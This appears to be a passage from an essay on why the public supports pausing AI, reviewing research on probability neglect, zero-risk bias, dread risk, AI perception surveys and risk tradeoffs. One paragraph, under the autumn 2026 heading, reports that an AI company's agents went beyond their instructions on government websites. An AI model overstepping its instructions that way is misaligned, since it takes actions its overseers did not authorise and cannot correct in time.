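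A voter who has heard conflicting probabilities may misjudge how likely a disaster is without ignoring its probability. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people one high and one low estimate of a risk, one from industry and the other from government. They treated the high estimate as more informative, whichever source it came from. Someone who hears one expert put the risk of extinction below 1% and another put it above 10% may likewise lean towards the higher figure.

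If people ignored probability completely, their support for a pause would also be unrelated to their estimates of the chance of extinction, but Rethink Priorities found a link in 2023. Its survey cannot show whether the estimates affected support, because fear of AI could have raised both.

A yes-or-no question makes probability neglect especially hard to detect. Suppose a respondent thinks a pause is justified whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. She will say yes whether the chance is 1% or 10%, just like someone who ignores the odds, even though she has taken them into account.

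Probability neglect could raise or lower support for a pause. People who respond as the shock participants did will want too much protection from AI catastrophe if it is very unlikely and too little if it is likely.

None of the experiments above was about AI, and the main polls on a pause did not give different respondents different odds. A direct test would ask people to suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, with the figure assigned at random. Half of each group would read a plain description of the catastrophe and half a vivid one. The researchers would tell everyone that a pause would halve the risk, so that beliefs about how well a pause works did not affect the comparison. They would then ask whether people supported a pause and how long a pause they would accept, since the length might vary with the odds even if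 the yes-or-no answers did not. They would also need to ask what odds people actually believed, because some would not accept the stated figure.

The test would need far more people than the arsenic studies had. Even a simpler version with two probabilities and two descriptions would need about 700 people in each of its four groups to reliably detect whether a vivid description reduced the effect of probability on support by 10 percentage points.

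If support for a pause and the length people accept rose with the odds after the plain description but stayed flat after the vivid one, fear would be the likely reason people ignored the odds. If they stayed flat after both descriptions, people might just be struggling with small numbers, as the insurance customers did. If they rose about equally after both, the zero-risk reading would lose its main psychological premise.

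## Whether people overvalue reducing a risk to zero

Fear is one psychological basis for the zero-risk reading. Another is that people may value removing a risk completely for its own sake, whether or not it frightens them much.

Some researchers have asked whether people will pay more to cut a risk to zero than for an equal cut that leaves some risk. Others have asked whether people will accept more total harm to bring one risk down to zero. Only accepting more total harm is zero-risk bias in the full sense, and it is much less common than paying more to reach zero.

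### What shoppers paid for the last cut

In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987), interviewers showed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, a fictitious insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner with a realistic label. The insecticide cost $10 and the cleaner $2. Each product caused two kinds of injury, and each kind occurred 15 times per 10,000 bottles. Shoppers said the most they would pay above that price for versions that lowered both rates to 10, to 5 and to zero. The difference between one answer and the next is the value they placed on each further cut of 5 injuries per 10,000 bottles.

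| Product and injuries | 15 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 to 0 | Shoppers who valued the last cut more than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide: inhalation and skin poisoning | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 | 65% |
| Insecticide: inhalation and child poisoning | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 | 75% |
| Cleaner: gassing and eye burns | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 | 59% |
| Cleaner: gassing and child poisoning | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 | 61% |

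All three cuts prevent the same number of injuries. Standard economic theory predicts that each will be worth a little less than the one before, partly because the shopper has less money left. The second cut was worth less than the first, but the third was worth four to eleven times as much as the second.

Part of that jump may come from scope neglect, as with the birds in the oil ponds. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a study in which people offered only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries. If shoppers had one price in mind for a "safer" product and another for a "safe" one, the middle cut would look almost worthless and the last cut would account for the whole difference. The shoppers also didn't have to pay the prices they gave, and they priced complete safety before the partial improvements,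 which may have seemed disappointing by comparison.

Later experiments also found a premium on reaching zero, though not always as large. In Nakayachi (1998), *An examination of zero-risk effect in willingness to pay for protective actions*, 144 undergraduates valued a reduction from 400 deaths to zero more than one from 800 to 400. But when people priced successive cuts in the cancer risk from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, they valued the last cut more than either of the two before it but barely half as much as the first. Nakayachi (2000), *Do People Actually Pursue Risk Elimination in Environmental Risk Management?*, concluded that the public will not always pursue perfect safety at great expense.

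None of these people gave up any safety to get a risk down to zero. Someone who enjoys owning a completely safe product can pay extra for it without making a mistake.

### The two landfills

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) did ask people to consider such a sacrifice in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*. They mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy, and about 430 replied.

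One question described two cities with leaking landfills, which caused 8 cancer cases a year in a city of 2 million people and 4 in a city of 1 million. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans. The plan that fully cleaned the smaller city's landfill prevented as many cases as each of the other two in the version shown to half the respondents, and one fewer in the version shown to the rest.

| Plan | Cases left, larger city | Cases left, smaller city | Total left | Cases prevented |
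|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both sites | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Fully clean the smaller city's site, version 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fully clean the smaller city's site, version 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

When the plans prevented the same number of cases, 18% ranked the full clean-up best. Random ranking would have put it first a third of the time, so this group had no general preference for reducing a risk to zero. When the full clean-up prevented one case fewer, 11% still ranked it best and another 31% ranked it second.

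Baron and colleagues counted all 42% as biased, because the plan that prevents the fewest cancer cases should rank last. But 31% preferred one of the better plans, so they would not have chosen the full clean-up if the decision had been theirs. The other 11% were willing to let one more person a year get cancer in order to clean one site completely.

Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. The respondents were not a sample of the public, and fewer than one in ten legislators who received the questionnaire returned it. Baron and colleagues cautioned that a mail survey could not reveal people's reasons.

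### Three possible causes

The first is the certainty effect, Kahneman and Tversky's (1979) term in *Prospect Theory* for people's tendency to give extra weight to outcomes they consider certain, compared with outcomes that are only probable. In the weighting curve for money losses from the Basel experiments, the weight of a very small chance is roughly proportional to the square root of that chance. Halving the chance therefore lowers its weight by only about 29%, while eliminating it lowers the weight by 100%.

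Someone who judged the landfill plans this way would prefer the full clean-up even in version 2. That plan removes all of the weight for the 1 million people in the smaller city and about 6% of it for the 2 million in the larger one, which is equivalent to freeing 1.13 million people from the risk. Partly cleaning both sites removes 29% of the weight for all 3 million people, which is equivalent to freeing 0.88 million, and concentrating on the larger city is equivalent to freeing 0.91 million.

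Thinking in proportions instead of totals leads to the same choice. In version 2, the full clean-up cuts cancer cases by 100% in one city and 12.5% in the other, an average of 56%. Partly cleaning both sites gives an average cut of 50%, and concentrating on the larger city gives 44%. A person who compares these averages overlooks that the larger city has twice as many cases to prevent.

People make this kind of error. In an experiment in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997), people were willing to pay less for government medical insurance when the number of patients it could not cure was higher, even though the number it could cure stayed the same.

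Neither explanation fully fits how shoppers valued the three cuts. The cuts removed 33%, 50% and 100% of the remaining risk, so someone thinking in proportions should have valued the second more than the first. The square-root rule predicts the same order. But shoppers valued the second cut least, which suggests that many of them were paying for any improvement, and then for complete safety.

The third possible cause is relief from worry. Residents of the smaller city can stop thinking about their water only if the landfill poses no danger, so only the full clean-up gives anyone peace of mind, and it does so for 1 million people. *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000) surveyed 122 risk experts and 150 other people, and found that worry largely explained why some wanted more action than others. Respondents also worried more about risks they thought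 more probable. But *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that when the odds were vague, worry influenced what people would pay for insurance much more than perceived probability did.

It is less clear that worry explains the premium on zero. If shoppers wanted peace of mind, they should have offered more to eliminate both of a product's risks together than the sum of their offers for each, since removing only one leaves something to worry about. Shoppers without young children offered $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisoning from the insecticide and $1.85 to eliminate skin poisoning, a total of $3.90, but $3.78 to eliminate both together. Viscusi and colleagues found no significant bonus for any of the four pairs of injuries and concluded that anxiety was probably not the cause.

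*Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction* (Ritov, Baron and Hershey, 1993) found that participants valued reducing a risk to zero even more when another risk would also fall to zero. This result is closer to what the worry explanation predicts.

### How much depends on the question

The share of people who choose to reduce a risk to zero varies so much between experiments that the method may create part of the effect. Schneider, Streicher and colleagues investigated this in four studies in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias* (2017).

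In the first, 121 students could win a second small gift or lose the one they had. They drew a ball from each of two pots and lost if either was a losing ball. Before drawing, they could remove either the only two losing balls from the safer pot or most of the losing balls from the riskier one. Clearing the safer pot left a 20% or 30% chance of losing, depending on the version, while the other option left about a 10% chance.

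Only 14% chose to clear the safer pot. The same students then read about a company that might transfer them to one of two distant sites. They could either cut the chance of a move to the first site from 20% or 30% to 5%, or cut the chance of a move to the second from 5% to zero. 47% chose to cut the second risk to zero. Choosing zero in one task did not significantly predict choosing it in the other, so the bias does not look like a stable trait.

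| Task | Participants | Chose zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with real balls | 121 | 14% |
| The same lottery, described on paper | 40 | 37.5% |
| Job transfer, first study | 121 | 47% |
| Job transfer, second study | 40 | 42.5% |
| Dividing first aid between two injured people | 50 | 4% |

In the first-aid task, reducing one risk to zero meant devoting all their effort to the less badly hurt person, who had a 5% chance of dying, and none to the other, who had a 30% chance. Most participants split their effort and said they wanted to be fair.

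Schneider and colleagues concluded that the bias is real, and that people use zero as a simple rule in some situations and not in others. But the measurement objection is stronger for some of their tasks than they allowed. A student reading quickly could take the second option in the transfer question to mean no transfer. Having two pots on the table makes the losing balls in the other pot harder to forget.

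In another task, 115 people divided ten losing balls between two pots that each held 50 winning balls. The 31% who put all ten in one pot counted as showing zero-risk bias. If drawing one losing ball was again enough to lose, their choice gave the best chance of winning, at 83.3% (50/50 × 50/60) compared with 82.6% (50/55 × 50/55) for an even split.

Their summary also overstates the earlier findings. They wrote that about 89% of the Greensboro shoppers would pay a premium for certainty, but that figure includes the 19% to 31% who valued the last two cuts in risk equally.

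### When zero is worth a premium

Eliminating a risk can bring practical benefits that a count of injuries or deaths leaves out. A parent who buys a harmless insecticide no longer has to lock it away, and families with young children paid by far the largest premium in Greensboro. The shoppers would not pay a bonus for removing both risks, but they may still have had this motive, because some precautions guard against only one kind of injury.

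A city with a fully clean landfill can likewise stop testing the water. In version 2 of the landfill question, the full clean-up results in one extra cancer case a year. If the money saved on testing could prevent two cases somewhere else, the full clean-up would be the best plan. The questionnaire didn't give the cost of testing, so a respondent who assumed it was high was not being irrational.

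Removing a risk can also end disagreement about how serious it is. In *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, a draft report funded by the Environmental Protection Agency, McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987) gave people in an experiment the chance to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40. The expected loss was $0.40, but the most common offer was about $1.00 and the next most common was nothing. Residents near a hazardous waste site in California were similarly split between those who dismissed the danger and those who thought it severe. A small remaining risk may therefore divide a community for years, even if officials explain the odds clearly.

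People who distrust those officials have a further reason to prefer zero, since it is easier to check that the waste is gone than that the remaining waste is harmless. The evidence for this is weaker. Nakayachi (1998) found in *How Do People Evaluate Risk Reduction When They Are Told Zero Risk Is Impossible?* that people trusted an agency just as much when they learned that it could not achieve zero risk. But they offered less money for the same reduction, so the demand for zero seems to depend partly on whether anyone presents it as possible.

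All these benefits require the risk to stay at zero. Participants in the experiments by Ritov and colleagues seem to have taken that into account, because they valued eliminating a risk less when its source remained.

### What would count as zero-risk bias about AI

Pollsters attach different conditions to a pause, and some require a risk closer to zero than others. The Future of Life Institute's wording, "until safety is proven", requires a risk near zero if people take "proven" literally, but they may not. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying, for example, would accept a very low risk. Verasight's condition, "until stronger regulations are in place", could be met while a substantial risk remained.

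If the public valued eliminating the risk much more than reducing it, the stricter condition should have attracted more support, but about two thirds backed each. The polls also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the zero-risk interpretation.

A pause is also unlike the landfill plan that attracted the biased respondents, because existing models stay in use, other countries may keep developing AI, and the danger from more powerful systems returns when the pause ends. If people value eliminating a risk less when its source remains, zero-risk bias should increase support for a pause less than it would for a permanent ban.

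Another Greensboro result may be more relevant. Interviewers asked shoppers how large a discount they would want on a product that caused 16 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles instead of 15. Between 62% and 77% would not buy it at any price, although all the shoppers regularly used products of that type. More powerful AI would likewise add to the risks people already live with. Someone who objects to any increase could support a pause without expecting existing risks to fall to zero.

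A clear test would resemble the town's choice between cleaning up its water and halving both hazards. Suppose AI creates a 4-in-1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic and an 8-in-1,000 chance of a war, and either would kill the same number of people. Halting work on biological AI would eliminate the pandemic risk but leave the war risk, for a total of 8 in 1,000. Safety rules for all AI would halve both risks, for a total of 6 in 1,000. A respondent who believes these figures, cares only about the number of deaths and still prefers the halt is showing the bias. If the same person switches to the safety rules once the halt would leave even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, then they preferred the halt because it reduced that risk to zero.

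| Answer | Is it zero-risk bias? |
|---|---|
| Supports a pause when the pollster names no alternative | Impossible to tell, because the respondent has not compared total risks |
| Supports a pause "until proven safe" | Not on its own, because the respondent may think the risk is large or mean "proven" loosely |
| Supports a pause in the belief that it reduces total risk the most | No, even if the belief is wrong |
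| Rejects any chance of extinction, whatever the cost in money or new medicines | No, because the respondent is refusing to trade one kind of value for another |
| Wants to end one AI danger completely, while accepting that another policy would save more lives | Yes, unless the respondent has a further reason, such as fairness |
| Supports a national ban despite believing that it would make a worldwide AI catastrophe more likely | Yes, if the appeal is that the country's own AI would pose no risk |

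The refusal to make tradeoffs, described in the fourth row, is common in surveys about public policy. Baron describes many respondents as wanting to "protect" certain values by treating them as absolutes. This can lead to costly policies, but it is a separate problem from misjudging how to reduce a risk.

None of the main polls on a pause told respondents the total risk under each policy, so we can't tell from them how many supporters have the bias. The closest test is an AI Policy Institute poll that made respondents choose between guardrails and a ban until AI is proven safe. Only 21% chose the ban. Some people may have thought the guardrails would remove the danger too, but if the public were determined to have zero risk, more people would probably have chosen the ban.

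## Whether the public sees AI as a dread risk

People who support a pause may have very different dangers in mind. A sudden catastrophe that nobody can stop is a dread risk, so research on dread helps explain why someone who pictures one would support a pause. It explains much less about someone worried about losing a job or falling for a scam.

### Measuring dread

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who developed the standard way of measuring dread, began by asking people to compare ordinary hazards. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), they had experts, students and members of two civic groups judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to power mowers. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

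The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year, but everyone else's followed it only loosely. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while experts thought it much less risky. Lay people expected it to kill few people in a normal year but a great many in a bad one. Almost 40% of respondents gave estimates implying more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over 25% gave estimates implying at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people immediately, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it happening in the following year.

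Participants also rated each hazard on nine scales, including how voluntary, controllable, familiar and catastrophic it was and how much dread it inspired. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few scores, and found that two scores were enough to represent all nine scales.

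Slovic called two dimensions of perceived risk "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard has a high dread score if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and a high unknown score if it seems new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Study participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants saw them as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill.

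In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that a hazard's dread score mattered most for policy. People wanted more risk reduction and stricter regulation for hazards with higher scores. If the public sees AI much as it saw nuclear power, this approach, known as the psychometric paradigm, predicts strong demand for a halt, even from people who expect few deaths in a typical year.

Slovic considered such concerns legitimate, and there may also be a demographic reason to fear sudden disasters more than gradual ones. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (2013) compares an event that kills 100 people at once with a hazard that kills 10 people a year for ten years. Most victims of the slower hazard live some years longer and may have children in that time, so the sudden event does more damage to the population. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* (2025) also treats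 dread as an evolved response that can be useful. Such a response can still lead people into greater danger.

### The roads after September 11

In the best-known example, many Americans avoided flying in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By one estimate, a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles, so driving a long distance instead was much riskier.

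In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer first looked at road deaths in the last three months of 2001. *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills* reports that he found 350 more deaths than the average for those months in the previous five years. The September 11 hijackers killed 256 people aboard the four planes.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the analysis to a full year. He first checked whether people had driven more. From January to August 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of 2000. After the attacks, the year-over-year increase rose to about 3%, stayed there for a year and then fell to 0.5%. The change was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips. Traffic there was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier.

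To estimate the deaths, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above that average before the attacks. Compared with this baseline, there were 317 extra fatal crashes from October to December 2001 and another 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so he estimated about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of people who died on the planes.

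The extra crashes averaged about 125 a month. In the five years before the attacks, the count for a given month had differed from that month's average by up to about 115, so a single month's excess would be weak evidence. The 12-month pattern is stronger evidence, because every month was above the baseline and the excess ended when the extra driving did.

Extra driving probably does not account for all the excess deaths. Traffic growth rose by only about 2 percentage points after the attacks, while fatal crashes were about 4% above the baseline. If the extra miles were as dangerous as any others, they would explain roughly half of the excess. Deaths per mile rose in late 2001, perhaps because people under stress drove less carefully.

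The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) later produced higher estimates in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*. After adjusting for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, they attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks, about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months, and as many as 2,300 deaths in total.

Neither study could follow individual travellers. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a published comment on the 2004 article, asked whether Gigerenzer had wrongly inferred what individuals did from national totals. Fewer people flew and more people died on the roads, but the totals cannot show that the people who died had given up flying. Comparisons between states help a little. Driving increased more in states close to New York, where fear was probably greatest,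 and even more clearly in states with a lot of highway per resident. Deaths then rose most where driving did. Some travellers may also have driven because new security checks had made flying slower, not because they were afraid.

Spain had a different experience after March 2004, when bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) reports that highway traffic also fell and fatal road accidents did not rise. Gigerenzer suggested that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less prone to dread a single attack.

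Dread therefore creates a countervailing risk only when people replace what they fear with something more dangerous. A pause on AI could have this effect if, for example, development moved to less careful companies or countries. The people harmed by the pause would be hard to identify, just as nobody can tell which of the roughly 36,000 fatal crashes in the year after the September 11 attacks resulted from someone's fear of flying.

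### How Germans rated 71 possible effects of AI

Advanced AI has several of the features that made people dread nuclear power, but the public may not dread AI in the same way.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) based its method on Slovic's but covered many possible effects of AI instead of rating one technology on many scales. It surveyed 1,100 people who broadly matched the German population. Each person judged 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, rating how likely and how useful each development was, how risky it was for them personally, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100.

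| Within ten years (paraphrased) | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| AI monitors our private lives | +56 | +67 | −28 | −51 |
| AI decides legal cases | −29 | +65 | −26 | −43 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
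| AI improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |

The destruction of humanity came 28th out of 71 for risk, below AI writing the news. If people reacted only to how bad an outcome would be, it should have come first. Participants thought it fairly unlikely, and if that is why they scored it lower, they were taking probability into account.

Participants may also have answered quickly. On average, they rated the destruction of humanity as less negative than AI reducing people's need for relationships with one another (−43 compared with −49), a ranking few people can believe. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the short scales capture quick reactions rather than careful assessments. Many participants may not have taken the statement about humanity seriously enough to imagine it.

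The survey had no questions about dread or catastrophic potential, so it can't show where AI falls on Slovic's two scores. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) argues more broadly that general risk ratings "merely scratch the surface" because they don't show what people's perceptions are based on. A score of +65 for AI in the courtroom could reflect fear of mistakes, of bias, or of having no human to appeal to.

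One answer does suggest a concern central to dread. When asked for the most important aim in governing AI, 45% of respondents chose human control and supervision, while 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer. But people can want human control over a hiring program as well as over a superintelligence, so this answer doesn't necessarily reflect dread.

### Benefit, risk and likelihood

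Brauner and colleagues' *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024) compared the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of whom also worked in Germany. It used a simple model to show how the public's views of risk and benefit combined into an overall rating of AI. Perceived benefit had a weight of 0.70 and perceived risk a weight of −0.36. If one person saw 10 points more benefit in AI than another, the model would put their overall rating 7 points higher, while 10 points more risk would lower it by 3.6 points. The model explained 82% of the variation between people.

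Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public, and about three times as much for the experts. If people dreaded AI, the danger should have tended to outweigh almost any benefit. However, most of the 71 statements described nothing catastrophic, so the weights mainly reflect attitudes to ordinary uses of AI. People might weigh risk and benefit differently if they were thinking about extinction.

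Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). The correlation was weaker among the experts, at −0.30. People may be letting a general like or dislike of AI decide both answers. If so, many who think AI is dangerous will not feel that a pause sacrifices much. But a person could also have good reasons to think that a technology is both dangerous and not very useful.

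Across the 71 statements, expected likelihood had no significant correlation with overall evaluation (0.05). This finding seems the most relevant to probability neglect, but it is very little evidence that people ignore the odds, because the question asked them to rate each development "assuming this development comes true". They were right to leave its likelihood out. Someone who weighs probabilities perfectly would still say that winning the lottery is good, however unlikely it is.

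The risk ratings are a slightly better test, because most people would call a danger riskier if it were more likely. Across statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was also weak (0.15) and not significant. But the statements ranged from AI being funny to AI running wars, and such differences in severity could easily hide the effect of likelihood. People who expected more of the developments to happen did see somewhat more risk (a correlation of 0.21).

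### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers and the public differ less over which harms matter than over how much good AI will do. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide and compared some of their answers with earlier surveys of the British public. Both groups most often picked the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

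The researchers also described, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most.

| Greatest worry | Share of AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 11% |
| Misuse | 10% |
| Misinformation | 9% |
| Effect on jobs | 7% |
| Keeping AI aligned with human values and under control | 4% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. The table supports that conclusion about their priorities, but it doesn't show that they consider catastrophe impossible. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could still name misuse as the greatest worry, because misuse is already happening. The comparison is also dated, since the public answered in 2023 and the researchers in mid-2024, before AI agents could do days of skilled work by themselves. Only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey.

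The public is more cautious than researchers, but both groups named the same top three harms. If dread explained the public's extra caution, the public should have named different harms and been much more concerned about catastrophe than researchers were. The two groups differed more over benefits, so many members of the public may want caution because they expect to gain little from AI.

### Extinction compared with present harms

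*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on how people compare extinction with harms that AI is already causing. Some participants read headlines about AI threatening humanity, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. In the largest experiment, 4,800 Americans then rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be if it happened.

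Respondents thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people were "much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond the main measures, which covered likelihood and impact rather than worry. Still, it makes sense for people to worry less about the less likely of two harms they consider equally serious.

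The impact scores are harder to justify, because participants scored a catastrophe that threatens humanity no higher than biased decisions or lost jobs, though it would be far worse. This looks more like the scope neglect in the bird experiment than dread, which should have raised the catastrophe's score above the others.

Frightening headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, without consistently lowering their concern about immediate harms. News coverage can therefore make AI seem more dangerous, though a handful of headlines had only a modest effect.

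Extinction also does badly as a campaign message. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

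Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind stronger rules, so they had good reason to look for messages that work. But a message that doesn't get people to sign a petition may still frighten them. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and therefore reject messages about extinction. If that is right, these messages may do badly partly because people dread extinction. The researchers also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern about control may therefore be as widespread as these everyday worries, even if it is less likely to spur people to act.

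Lists of themes can also suggest answers to respondents, so it helps to look at unprompted answers. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a survey of 3,543 Australians, 65% of whom took the view in the title. Extinction was not among the five most common reasons they gave, which were a loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%), environmental damage (18%), misinformation (17%) and lost jobs (14%).

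When Roy Morgan asked specifically about extinction, 25% of Australians said that AI posed such a risk within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. That is far fewer than the 65% who were negative about AI overall, so at least about 40% were negative without seeing a risk of extinction. Fear of extinction cannot explain their answers, and it may not be the main reason for negative answers among those who did see the risk.

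### Jobs and other everyday worries

Americans have become more worried about jobs as AI has improved. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected this over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Gallup also found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. This share rose most among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%.

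People are much less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of workers were concerned about AI making their job obsolete, up from 21%. The gap suggests that many people care about how AI will affect the country's workers in general, or their children, and not only their own pay.

People also gave practical reasons for opposing data centres. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed having one built in their community. The pollsters offered these opponents three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Catastrophic risk was not on the list, so nobody could choose it. Still, many people could support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal to stop building data centres without fearing superintelligence.

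The Quinnipiac and Gallup polls show that worry about jobs is widespread and rising, but not that it is greater than fear of catastrophe, because neither pollster reported a question about extinction. The Australian survey and the message test compare the two concerns more directly, and jobs ranked higher in both.

### After the autumn of 2026

All of these surveys ended before OpenAI's second pause in late September 2026. The disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites gave people a real example of AI escaping control, which could have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The headline experiments suggest that such news would raise fear of catastrophe somewhat without reducing worry about jobs.

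It is still unclear whether the public has come to see AI as a dread risk. About the same share of Americans said AI was developing too fast in October as in February, but the two polls came from different organisations, and neither shows why people gave that answer. Fear of catastrophe could have grown among people who already thought AI was moving too fast, without changing the total. Repeating Roy Morgan's extinction question or the headline experiments would be a better way to find out.

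### Dread or ordinary concerns

Based on evidence up to mid-2026, ordinary concerns explain most of the public's general caution about AI better than dread of catastrophe does. People raise these concerns unprompted, consider them more likely than extinction, and say they are more likely to act on them. This weakens the zero-risk reading, which is most persuasive when people have a single terrifying outcome in mind.

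Dread could still affect opinion on a pause in particular. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, lists loss of control among the public's main concerns, alongside jobs and privacy. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, many people, especially those who scored highest on its knowledge test, called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Someone might want general rules for AI because they worry about jobs and scams, but want a halt to the most powerful systems because they worry about extinction. None of the surveys above compared each person's greatest worry with their view on a pause, so they cannot show how common that combination is.

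Worries about jobs can also lead people to support a pause on more powerful AI systems. The pause would not do what they hope, because employers could still replace workers with the AI they already have.

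## What a pause could cost and what it could prevent

Whether a pause is good policy depends on its effects, regardless of why people support it. A pause could prevent a catastrophe, but it would also delay AI's benefits and might create new dangers, so it is a risk-risk tradeoff.

### Four kinds of countervailing risk

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener sorted countervailing risks into four kinds, based on whether the new risk resembles the original one and whether it falls on the same people (Esty, 1996, *What's the Risk in Risk?*).

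Fuel-economy rules for cars can produce two kinds of risk tradeoff. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more and burn some of the petrol they would have saved (a risk offset). The rules also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, in which drivers are more likely to die in a crash (a risk substitution). A community that blocks a waste incinerator may push it into a community with less political influence (a risk transfer). Cleaning up a toxic site protects the neighbours from cancer but can injure the workers who do it (a risk transformation).

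| Kind | New risk | Who bears it | Possible example for a pause on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same type | Same people | Developers catch up so quickly after the pause that they lose control of AI |
| Risk substitution | Different type | Same people | People die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure |
| Risk transfer | Same type | Different people | Work moves to a country with weaker safeguards, and accidents happen there |
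| Risk transformation | Different type | Different people | A rival country gets ahead and uses AI to coerce its neighbours |

In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) warned that people exaggerate some of these tradeoffs. Workers who clean up toxic sites would risk injury in other jobs too, so only the added risk counts against the clean-up. Similarly, only deaths that AI would have prevented count against a pause. Wiener thought regulators should aim for the largest net reduction in risk, which sometimes means accepting a side effect.

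### Delayed medical advances

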